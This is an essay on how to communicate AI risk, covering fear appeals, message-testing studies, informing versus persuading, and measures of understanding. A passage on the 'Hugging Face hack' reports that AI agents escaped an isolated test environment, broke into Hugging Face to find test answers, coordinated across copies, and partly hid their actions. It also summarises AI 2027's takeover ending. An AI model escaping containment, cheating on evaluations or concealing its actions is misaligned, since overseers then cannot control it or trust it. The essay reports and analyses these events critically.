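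Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a repeated behaviour such as exercise. This suggests it is easier to frighten someone into signing one petition about AI than into campaigning for years, which is usually what it takes to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

These experiments tell us less about fear than one might expect, because only 71 of the 248 studies measured how frightened people were, mostly to check that the message had worked as intended. The link from fear to behaviour is also disputed. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of messages about dangerous driving, cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argue that knowing someone has become afraid doesn't tell us whether they will, for example, sell shares,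 check the forecast or run away.

There is little evidence on behaviour, even where researchers could collect it fairly easily. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles on frightening messages about vaccination. The messages generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than the same information without the frightening part. One study can't settle the matter, but it shows that a change in attitudes may be a poor guide to what people go on to do.

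Experts still disagree about whether fear appeals are worth using. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the argument back at least to 1969. It reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours the technique, while some psychologists think it works only in very rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment that appears to be an exception. Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues showed people images of children with diseases that vaccines prevent, which made the viewers more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

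That result matters to anyone who wants to inform people as well as influence them. The meta-analysis covered attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and did not select experiments by whether they measured comprehension. A fear appeal could therefore count as a success for getting people to the clinic even if it left them with a worse understanding of vaccines.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

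Johanna, an Oxford master's student, applied these ideas to AI in an experiment with 1,200 Americans and described it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The experiment randomly assigned participants to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

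Johanna then asked participants to rate the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and to say how likely they thought it was within five and ten years. The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among people who read no article, 2% gave the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful one. The fearful article also cut the share who gave the lowest rating to a third of that in the no-article group. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

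Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Johanna asked whether people would favour a federal agency that regulates AI the way the FDA approves medicines. Readers of each of the three articles supported this more than people who had read nothing. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so chance could account for them. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that reading about AI risk raises support for regulation, but little evidence that a hopeful tone raises it more than a fearful one.

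Johanna attributes the hopeful article's result at least partly to readers finding it more credible and thinking that regulation would work. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to have caused it, since people who felt more fear were also more supportive of regulation. This fits the theory that a threat leads people to act when they see an effective remedy. But she randomly assigned only the articles, so people who were already nervous about technology may have both felt more afraid while reading and been more willing to regulate it, whatever the article said.

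The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and people who felt more hopeful supported the pause less. One plausible reason is that a pause appeals to people who think events are getting out of control, while a new regulator appeals to people who think someone could manage them. If that is right, "support for action on AI" is too broad a goal for a campaign. Advocates of a pause and advocates of a regulator might need different messages, and either message could weaken the other group's case.

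Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information on AI risk, or talk to somebody about it, in the next six months. These effects were small, and Johanna did not follow up to see whether people did so. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotional tone, so something else about the writing could explain the differences. She did not test whether people understood what they had read, and a reader could move from 1 to 7 on her scale while misunderstanding how an AI system might escape control.

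Supporters of AI can use hope in the same way. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (*Science Communication*, 2026) reports two experiments with messages about scientific agreement on socially beneficial AI. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and in turn to more support for AI research. Hope played a larger part among people who thought that scientists could work together effectively. People's beliefs about how many scientists agree do not measure how well they understand AI, so these experiments also leave open whether the audience learned much about the technology.

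### Which risks people respond to

Campaigners also have to choose which risk to talk about. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

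Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so each person saw each message about three times on average. A message's score rises when people choose it as most compelling, falls when they choose it as least compelling, and is zero if they do both equally often. Researchers like this method, called maximum difference scaling, because it stops people from giving every message a high mark.

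Messages about jobs came first. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied the least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in their detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

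This ranking only compares messages with each other, so it doesn't show whether the lowest-ranked message would persuade anyone who saw it on its own. The study had no control group that saw no messages. Johanna's study had one, and its articles about existential risk raised both perceived risk and support for regulation. The two results are compatible, because a message about extinction could persuade people but still be less persuasive than a message about their jobs.

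With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can also lower a whole theme's score. Mental health did poorly mainly because people disliked a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score was about zero. Wording may have lowered the existential messages' scores too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than writing style.

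People may also be bad at predicting what would make them act. The researchers recorded which messages people found compelling, but did not count signatures or letters. In their focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious problem for a campaign about jobs, because workers who respond by retraining put no pressure on the government.

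Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why existential risk messages performed poorly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. The explanation based on fear of death looks the weakest. Tannenbaum and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 248 studies, 89 of which used messages that mentioned death. They tested three predictions from terror management theory, which concerns how people defend themselves against thoughts of dying, and found support for none of them.

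The explanation based on experience is stronger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that vivid stories can help highlight the risks of AI, particularly when they put a human face on those risks. The paper does not judge whether more concern is a good thing, and it adds that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far in raising concern about nuclear power. A story can make a danger easier to imagine without showing how likely it is.

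Engagious found something similar in its focus groups, which it held separately for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In its dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to a script, which showed researchers how they reacted to each part. The first script, tested in late July, told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

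In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack, including how the OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and writes that future dangers no longer struck people as implausible scaremongering. But the firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The story of the hack may well have produced this effect, but the comparison can't separate its influence from that of the other changes.

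The firm's summary doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants or the size of any effect. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready* (2026) reports on two other focus groups that Engagious helped to run. They had 12 voters in total, and NPR told readers that the numbers were not statistically significant because the groups weren't a scientific poll. Focus groups are good for finding out why an argument fails, as the warnings from company bosses did with conservatives, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many Americans a message would persuade.

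Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the opposing side and reports that participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. The firm describes the script's arguments as weak, so a campaign for AI safety shouldn't expect its real opponents to use them.

Neither Engagious nor Trippenbach and colleagues report testing what people understood. This is a pity for the Hugging Face incident, which is real evidence and belongs in an informative message as well as a persuasive one. A few follow-up questions could have shown whether the horrified participants knew what the model had done and how far that was from a system nobody could shut down.

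### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics object that warnings that raise concern about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain who took part in the second experiment.

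Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which stops researchers from choosing their predictions after seeing the answers.

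The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

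The results for present harms went in both directions. In the first experiment, existential headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, they reduced the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but that result narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the effect was a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

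The experiments have less to do with concern than their summary suggests. Hoes and Gilardi write that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, but they report ratings of how capable AI is of causing a harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how much impact it would have. Someone could consider biased hiring software very likely without worrying about it. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones but thought the two would have a similar impact if they happened. This is odd if "existential" includes human extinction, and it is unclear what people had in mind when they answered.

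A comprehension test could have helped explain this, but none of the 19 outcomes in the three experiments tested what people understood about AI. The critics are also worried about more than what people think a few minutes after reading headlines. Ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so attention to extinction could still crowd out attention to present harms in a parliament or a newsroom, even if it doesn't do so for survey respondents.

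### When the best message is about another risk

If the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues is right, people respond most to messages about jobs. An organisation that wants to prevent AI catastrophe would then have to either talk about catastrophe and reach fewer people, or talk about jobs and hope that this helps prevent catastrophe too.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with present harms. They think public anger over an issue such as chatbots and teenage suicide could lead governments to require pre-release safety tests, independent audits and whistleblower protections. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security. They offer the comparison as a way to think about the problem, not as a prediction,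 and admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

The plan seems more likely to work for some present harms than for others. Tests for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm could plausibly develop into tests for more dangerous abilities. The policies for dealing with job losses are very different. In the poll that Common Dreams reported, around three-quarters of voters supported a guaranteed jobs programme for people who lose their work to AI. Such a programme might be an excellent idea, but it would not stop a company from losing control of a model.

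The most popular message may be the wrong choice even for a campaigner who cares only about results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a message about jobs gets 30 out of every 100 people to write to their representative, and three of those letters ask for something that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A message about extinction gets only 10 out of 100 to write, but six of their letters ask for something that would reduce that risk. Either message could do better in reality, and nobody can tell which by asking people what they find compelling.

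Campaigners may not have to stop talking about catastrophe. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and mass death from AI-assisted weapons is also an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues caution that worries about world security at the time probably raised the weapons messages' scores, and that these messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Still, the results suggest that people can respond to a catastrophe when they can picture it.

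Engagious recommends including catastrophe in the message, but late. Its script starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face incident, catastrophic risks and finally policies. Including catastrophe at least tells the audience what the campaign is about. But participants had already supported the policies without worrying about catastrophe, so their approval at the end doesn't show that the argument about catastrophe persuaded them.

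The advice to start with present harms can also distort people's view of those harms. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a story about a suicide may lead them to think such cases are more common than they are. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using vivid stories of real harms regardless of how common those harms are. A campaign that follows this advice could mislead its audience about the risk even if everything it prints is true.

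Surveys might not show which harm from AI people are worried about. When Noah Wilson gave people a few minutes of material on AI's catastrophic risks, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A successful campaign about jobs could produce equally high figures for concern about "AI" and support for "regulation", even if nobody in its audience had thought about catastrophe. To find out, researchers would need to ask people which harm they were worried about and what they expected the regulation to prevent.

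## Where informing ends and persuading begins

Engagious told focus groups about the Hugging Face hack to find out whether the story would win support for regulating AI. A civil servant might tell a minister about the same hack, in much the same words, so that the minister can decide whether to regulate. Whether each is informing or persuading could depend on what they intend, which facts they choose, how the message influences people, or what people believe afterwards. Sometimes the same message counts as informing by one of these criteria and persuading by another.

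### What the communicator wants

The same words can inform or persuade, depending on what the communicator intends. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, calls persuasion "directional" because persuaders give their reasons in order to produce a chosen result. Brown accepts that communicators who aim to inform may also share their opinions. Advice not to smoke can be part of informing people, because many of them want to know what health professionals think.

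Other people can only guess at a communicator's intentions. OpenAI (2026) described the Hugging Face hack as an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and said it was sharing early findings to help people who defend computer systems. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun argues that a company warning of its technology's dangers is also telling investors how powerful the technology is. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, suggests in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of AI "going rogue" moves the blame from the experimenters to the model. But OpenAI didn't use the word "rogue" in its statement, and it acknowledged reducing the models' safeguards for the test, which it would have had reason to leave out if it wanted to avoid blame. OpenAI may have wanted both to help defenders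 and to impress investors.

The changes communicators make when they test a message can be better evidence of their aim than their own account of it. In *Negotiating Tensions Between Theory and Design in the Development of Mailings*, Witteman, Presseau and colleagues (2017) describe how they designed booklets for people in Ontario who had recently had a heart attack. Without further treatment, about 10 in 100 of these patients die within a year, compared with about 2 in 100 of those who take all the recommended drugs and attend cardiac rehabilitation. Yet a year after their heart attack, up to half of Ontario's patients no longer take all the drugs.

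The first version of the booklet showed taking the drugs and not taking them as two paths that looked roughly equal. The designers showed drafts to ten patients and one patient's wife, and moved towards persuasion as they considered the responses. In the final version, the recommended path was a solid line that the designers had already ticked, and the other path was a dotted line leading away from it.

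The researchers also changed how they presented the death rates. The first version scattered symbols for deaths across a chart, which readers found confusing. The final version focused on how many early deaths treatment could prevent, and readers called it clearer and more compelling. A change that made the booklet more persuasive may also have made it easier to understand, although the researchers relied on readers' comments and did not test their understanding. However, a reader who learns only that treatment saves about 8 people in 100 may not realise that about 90 in 100 would have survived the year without it.

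Witteman and colleagues defend their persuasive design by arguing that most people want to live longer and in better health, and that the treatments have proven benefits. They acknowledge that patients can have valid reasons to stop treatment, and that some members of their own team leaned towards informing and others towards persuading. The balanced layout never suited the project's aim, which was to encourage people to use the treatments. A patient who understood everything and stopped a drug because of its side effects would still have counted against the project.

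A team writing about AI could move in the same direction by small, reasonable steps. It might cut a paragraph on uncertainty because readers found it confusing, then a counterargument because it made the message less compelling to readers. The team would have a weaker defence than the heart researchers, because nobody has measured how many lives an AI law would save.

### Which facts they choose

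Brown thinks persuasion commonly works by selecting facts. She borrows an example from the philosopher Robin McKenna, in which a doctor tells his patient, Craig, a lot about the benefits of assistive technologies and little about their downsides. Everything the doctor says may be true. But when people ask for our attention, we assume they are telling us what is relevant, so if the doctor mentions no serious downsides, Craig will reasonably conclude that the doctor knows of none.

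Public health agencies often do something similar with numbers, according to Brown. They might report that a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The first figure is relative to the patient's existing risk and the second is absolute, so the benefit looks far larger than the harm. If only 4 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack without the drug, it prevents one heart attack for every liver injury it causes. A campaigner who says that a pause would halve the risk of AI catastrophe also omits the starting risk, and halving a 40% risk is very different from halving a 0.1% risk.

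Brown calls persuasion "sneaky" when it looks like balanced information. An agency that writes in neutral, moderately scientific language leads readers to expect that it has left out nothing important. People expect more candour from a friend than from a used-car salesman, who they assume will keep quiet about a car's faults. Brown thinks communicators should assume an audience expects balance when its expectations are unclear, because misleading people who trust you is worse than being honest with people who don't.

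The strongest objection to this is that every writer has to select what to include and how to frame it. A one-page briefing on AI risk leaves out nearly everything researchers know about AI. Its writer also has to choose an opening sentence and decide between "a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "a 90% chance of avoiding one". If selection and framing make a message persuasive, then no message is purely informative, and campaigners might as well choose whatever helps their cause.

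Brown agrees that communicators have to select facts, but she distinguishes choosing what the audience would find relevant, given its own values, from choosing what will move the audience. A writer who wants to help readers decide and has room for five facts will often choose different ones from a writer who wants to win readers over. The difference is one of degree, because a writer can lean slightly or heavily towards one conclusion, but it is still large between Craig's doctor and a doctor who describes the downsides properly.

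One way to judge how far a message leans toward persuasion is to ask whether the communicator would accept either choice from a well-informed reader. A doctor explaining treatments for prostate cancer could accept a patient's decision to have surgery or to do nothing, but Yudkowsky and Soares could not accept a decision to build superhuman AI.

A researcher who privately favours audits can pass this test without liking a reader's choice, if she thinks she has done her job well when the reader understands the evidence and opposes them. People are likely to flatter themselves when they answer, so a more specific question helps. Suppose a trial of her article found that readers understood more but supported audits less. She is persuading rather than informing if she would rewrite the article until support rose instead of publishing it unchanged.

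The test shows what communicators are aiming for, but a writer who would accept any choice can still mislead people through carelessness. Fischhoff's materiality standard, which a message meets if it contains the facts that would change people's choices, reveals that problem. In the FDA guide, he also applies the standard to persuasive messages, such as appeals to evacuate a dangerous place, so a campaign can meet it and still be trying to persuade.

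### Reasons, mistakes and lies

Philosophers often define persuasion as influencing people by giving them reasons, and treat it as the opposite of manipulation. They have no agreed definition of manipulation, but proposed definitions include tricking people, leading them into mistakes, bypassing their reasoning, and pressuring them without going as far as a threat. Brown argues that a message can be both persuasive and manipulative.

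Her example is an imaginary anti-smoking leaflet. It gives smokers real reasons to quit, such as the risk of lung disease and the distress their death would cause their families. It also describes what the health service spends on treating smokers and lists other things the money could pay for, including school meals. A reader might wrongly infer that the government will spend the savings on school meals. If they quit partly for that reason, the leaflet has both given them real reasons and manipulated them.

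The leaflet also includes pictures of diseased lungs. Brown considers the reply that such pictures could make people's beliefs more accurate, because a smoker who has never taken the danger seriously may need a shock. She expects this to happen sometimes, but thinks it is hard to design a message that frightens most people by the right amount. This would be even harder for AI campaigners, because experts disagree about how large the danger from AI is.

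Deception is narrower than manipulation, and means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Craig's doctor could deceive him using only true statements, by leaving out the downsides so that Craig would think there were none. Manipulation doesn't require false beliefs. A campaigner who shames people into signing a petition may manipulate them even if everything they believe about the petition is correct.

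Someone who says "we want a pause, here is our evidence, and here is the best case against us" is trying to persuade people, and is doing so honestly if the claims are accurate. Brown's definition of persuasion doesn't fit this person well, because it includes selecting reasons in a way that distorts the evidence. Treating distortion as a common fault in persuasion is more useful than making it part of the definition, since otherwise a fair-minded campaigner would not count as persuading anyone.

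Asking whether a message works through reasons or through mistakes separates honest persuasion from manipulation, but it can't separate persuading from informing, because both can work through reasons. Looking at the message's effect on the audience can reveal mistakes it has caused, but this can't separate persuading from informing either. An attempt to persuade may change nobody's mind, and a fair account of strong new evidence may move almost everyone in the same direction.

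### An alarming event without its context

The Hugging Face hack began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had loosened the safeguards that normally block such work and ran the test in an environment it intended to isolate from the internet. Its AI agents, which can take long series of actions without further instructions, got out of that environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

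A campaign leaflet might say only "An OpenAI system went rogue and hacked another company." Whether this is true depends on what "rogue" means. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent had not run amok but had cheated at the task OpenAI gave it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" fits if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. *Scientific American* published their comments on the same day that *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the agent "ran amok".

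Readers of the leaflet wouldn't know that OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had reduced their safeguards. They also wouldn't know that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, or that the damage it had disclosed by 22 July was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. Someone might picture an ordinary chatbot turning on its users and vote differently as a result. Two members of Congress responded to the hack with a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A voter who knew that the hack started in a badly isolated test might think rules on testing were more urgent.

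People who want to reassure the public also leave things out. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) relays an analysis by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and blames the engineers who disabled safeguards and let the experiment continue. The conservative American site also describes the supposed 1,200 rogue systems as one model run 1,200 times. It doesn't mention that, according to outside investigators cited in The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, these copies found ways to communicate, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. Some also explored ways to hide parts of what they were doing. Townhall's readers could end up as poorly informed as the leaflet's readers, but less concerned.

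An advocate can include the context and still argue for a conclusion. A *Guardian* article, reposted in SoylentNews' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents are a Wake-up Call*, explains that some guardrails were off and that the models were not malicious. It then asks whether anyone should build dangerous systems that people can't control. The article is openly persuasive and calls the incident about as terrifying as it sounds, but it gives readers who disagree most of the facts they need to explain why.

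Even so, the *Guardian* article and Townhall differ on an important fact. The *Guardian* reports that nobody at OpenAI seemed to notice what the agents were doing for a whole weekend, while Townhall reports that engineers saw a model exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. The journalist Eoin Higgins points out in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that METR, one of the outside investigators, did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. An informative account would tell readers that these reports conflict, because better monitoring would do little good if the people watching decided not to act.

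### One probability without its spread

A leaflet might accurately quote a respected researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50%, but not mention that other researchers give much lower figures. Readers would probably assume that 50% is a fairly typical estimate, because people who quote an unusual estimate usually say that it is unusual.

This omission could change the decision of the voter in the audit example, who should back the law if it has more than a one in six chance of averting serious harm. Suppose this voter thinks the law has an even chance of preventing any serious harm that would otherwise occur. If the chance of harm is 50%, the law has a 25% chance of averting it, and the voter should back the law. If the chance of harm is 10%, the law has only a 5% chance of averting it, and the voter should oppose the law. A voter who sees both estimates learns that the decision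 depends on which researcher to believe, but one who sees only the leaflet doesn't know that the researchers disagree.

The spread matters less if every credible estimate leads to the same choice. If researchers' estimates all fell between 40% and 90%, this voter should back the law at either end of the range, and giving only one figure from that range would do little harm. Voters with different values might still need to see the whole range.

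Quoting only a researcher who puts the chance at 1% would mislead people in the opposite direction. Lack of space is a poor excuse in either case, because giving the lowest and highest credible estimates takes only one more sentence. If a leaflet looks like a neutral summary of expert opinion, a campaigner who has room for that sentence but leaves it out because it would weaken the message is persuading sneakily, in Brown's sense.

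### A detailed story about the future

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells the story of an imaginary AI company month by month. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, people slow down and keep control. The story is fictional, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors also intended it as a forecast.

Dahlstrom and Scheufele (2018), in *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling*, warn that stories can persuade people whether or not their factual claims are valid, and that people thinking in stories give single cases too much weight as evidence. Extra detail helps readers imagine a scenario but makes it less likely that events will follow it exactly. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the previous steps have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). A reader who found every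 step plausible might guess a much higher figure.

Defenders of such scenarios can fairly reply that many other sequences of events could end just as badly. But readers then need an estimate that covers all of those sequences, and one story can't provide it. The story may be more useful to officials trying to think of new safeguards, since they can look for moments when somebody could have intervened.

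Kokotajlo and his co-authors invited other people to write competing scenarios, which suggests that they wanted readers to examine the forecast as well as believe it. A campaigner who gave voters the same text because the extinction ending frightens them would be using it to persuade. This would be manipulation, because the campaigner would be relying on voters to mistake a vivid story for a probable one.

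Retelling a story makes this problem worse. Little and Dunstone (2025), in *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, review experiments in which people passed stories along a chain. People remembered more when stories contained threats to survival, negative events or relationships between people, all of which *AI 2027* has. Events that could be taken as good or bad also became more negative in the retelling. A minister who hears about *AI 2027* from a colleague may therefore hear about the extinction but not the other ending.

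Little and Dunstone also interviewed 19 science communicators, all of whom worried about using negative information. Some feared it would leave audiences feeling helpless, and one suspected that people would dismiss an alarming story because it seemed designed to provoke them. Dahlstrom and Scheufele suggest using stories to show how scientists reason. A scenario written that way could follow forecasters as they disagreed about each step and changed their estimates, though it would probably be less exciting to read. Only trials can show how much readers would learn from it.

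### A balanced briefing from a campaign

An organisation that campaigns for a pause in AI development could send legislators a briefing that sets out the arguments on both sides in neutral language and still be trying to persuade them. According to the FDA guide, messages that present both sides and refute the opposing one are more effective than one-sided messages. Even a campaign that cared only about winning would therefore have a good reason to include the case against a pause, as long as it could answer that case.

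Opponents of a pause could help judge whether the briefing is balanced. If it includes what they consider their best arguments, such as the medical advances a pause might delay, legislators are getting something close to the real disagreement. A briefing that includes only arguments that are easy to refute is mostly balanced in appearance only.

The organisation could also test the briefing on legislators' staff. Suppose the staff understood the issue better afterwards but became less supportive of a pause. A campaign that would still send the briefing is informing legislators, even though it hopes they will agree with it. Most campaigns would probably rewrite it, because their donors gave money to bring about a pause. The rewritten version might still be accurate and useful, but it would be advocacy.

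An organisation that wants a pause in AI development should say so on the first page of its briefing to legislators. Legislators who know this can read the briefing more sceptically and ask the other side what is missing. But a legislator with ten minutes to read it may never ask, so stating its position doesn't excuse the organisation for leaving out material facts.

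## Measuring understanding, decision quality and concern

A campaign that tests its briefing on legislators' staff can't tell whether they learned anything if it asks only how worried they are, or whether they now support its policy if it asks only factual questions. Researchers have ways to measure worry and factual knowledge, and to judge whether a choice suits the person who made it, but a message can score well on any one of these measures for the wrong reason.

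### Testing what people know

The most direct way to test understanding is to ask people about the material facts. Before a vote on AI audits, for example, a researcher might ask whether the law covers models that a company uses only internally.

The AI message studies described earlier measured attitudes but not knowledge. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured both in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They picked one of their factual questions at random and paid 0.50 euros or dollars for a correct answer, which gave people a reason to think. One question was how systems such as ChatGPT work. Only 24% correctly chose prediction techniques over a fixed set of rules or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain.

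People guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so the respondents did worse than chance. Many of them probably had a mistaken idea of how chatbots work, which is a different problem from having no idea. (A few may have chosen the brain because they had heard that engineers loosely modelled neural networks on it.)

Battiston and colleagues also asked respondents how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers, and about 12% came within five of the correct number. But few people would vote differently if they learned the number, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that someone can't make good decisions about automation.

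The respondents answered these questions before they read anything. Most of them then read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. They had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and could go back and reread it. They probably read the text, then, but they could have found the answers on the page and soon forgotten them. To measure learning, researchers would have to take the text away and compare the readers' answers with those of people who never saw it.

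Application questions are harder, because they ask people to use a fact in a case the message didn't mention. Suppose a leaflet explains that an audit law applies to any model whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Most readers could repeat that rule. An application question might describe a company that trains a model below the limit and runs 10,000 copies of it, then ask whether the law applies. Readers who understand the rule will see that the number of copies makes no difference.

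### Telling true claims from false ones

People who have just read a frightening leaflet may agree with almost any frightening statement about AI. If a test contains only true statements, they will appear to know a lot. Researchers can avoid this by mixing true claims with false ones and calculating how well people tell them apart:

**Discrimination = share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted**

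A perfect score is 100 percentage points. Someone who accepts every claim scores zero (100% minus 100%), as does someone who rejects every claim. Someone who decides by tossing a coin scores zero on average.

The false claims should err in both directions. "The agents that hacked Hugging Face wanted to destroy the company" is too alarming, and "The agents never got out of OpenAI's test environment" is too reassuring. If all the false claims exaggerated the danger, a reader who dismissed everything said about AI risk would reject them all and seem better informed than they were. The true claims should also include both alarming and reassuring ones, so that being generally worried or generally relaxed helps with some claims and hurts with others.

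### Whether the choice suits the person

A person can know all the facts and still make a choice that conflicts with what they care about. In *A measure of informed choice*, Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001) therefore define an informed choice as one that rests on relevant knowledge, agrees with the person's values, and is carried out. Their measure, designed for medical screening, has eight questions about knowledge and four about the person's attitude to the test, and also records whether the person takes the test.

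Under this measure, a person makes an informed choice only if they know enough and act in line with their attitude to the test, whether that means taking it or declining it. The measure therefore doesn't favour either option. In a referendum on AI audits, it would count informed supporters and informed opponents equally.

Researchers have to decide how much knowledge is enough. In *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026), a score above 4 on this measure counts as good knowledge, so one more correct answer can turn an uninformed choice into an informed one. Sprosen and colleagues report that standards for the cut-off vary, and that critics think the yes-or-no categories oversimplify choices and leave out how people deliberate. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a study by Danish researchers, kept the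 full scores for knowledge and attitudes because the researchers considered such cut-offs arbitrary.

Many researchers leave out values. Sprosen and colleagues examined 16 systematic reviews and found no agreement on how to define or measure informed choice. One of those reviews covered 49 trials of decision aids, which are materials that help patients choose. Of these trials, 36 measured knowledge, but only 12 measured whether patients' choices matched their values.

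Marteau and colleagues' measure can also miss persuasion, because it uses people's attitude to the option itself, and a persuasive message can change that attitude and the choice together. Suppose a film makes viewers feel positive about an audit law, and they vote for it. Their votes will match their attitudes, even if the film gave them no reason to think the law would work. The knowledge questions offer some protection against this. Researchers could also ask about broader values before showing the film, such as how long a delay in new medicines people would accept to make AI safer.

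Other instruments measure how people feel about their decision. The Decisional Conflict Scale uses 16 statements to score people's uncertainty about what to do from 0 (none) to 100. A low score doesn't show that someone understood the information, since a person who believes a misleading leaflet may feel very sure. The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire is more useful here because one part tests people's understanding and in another they rate how well they think they understood, so comparing the two shows whether they are overconfident.

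### A trial where better-informed women wanted less screening

Breast screening saves lives, but it also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and women may then have treatment they don't need. Researchers call this overdetection. *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* (Hersch, Barratt and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2015) reports the effects of telling women about it.

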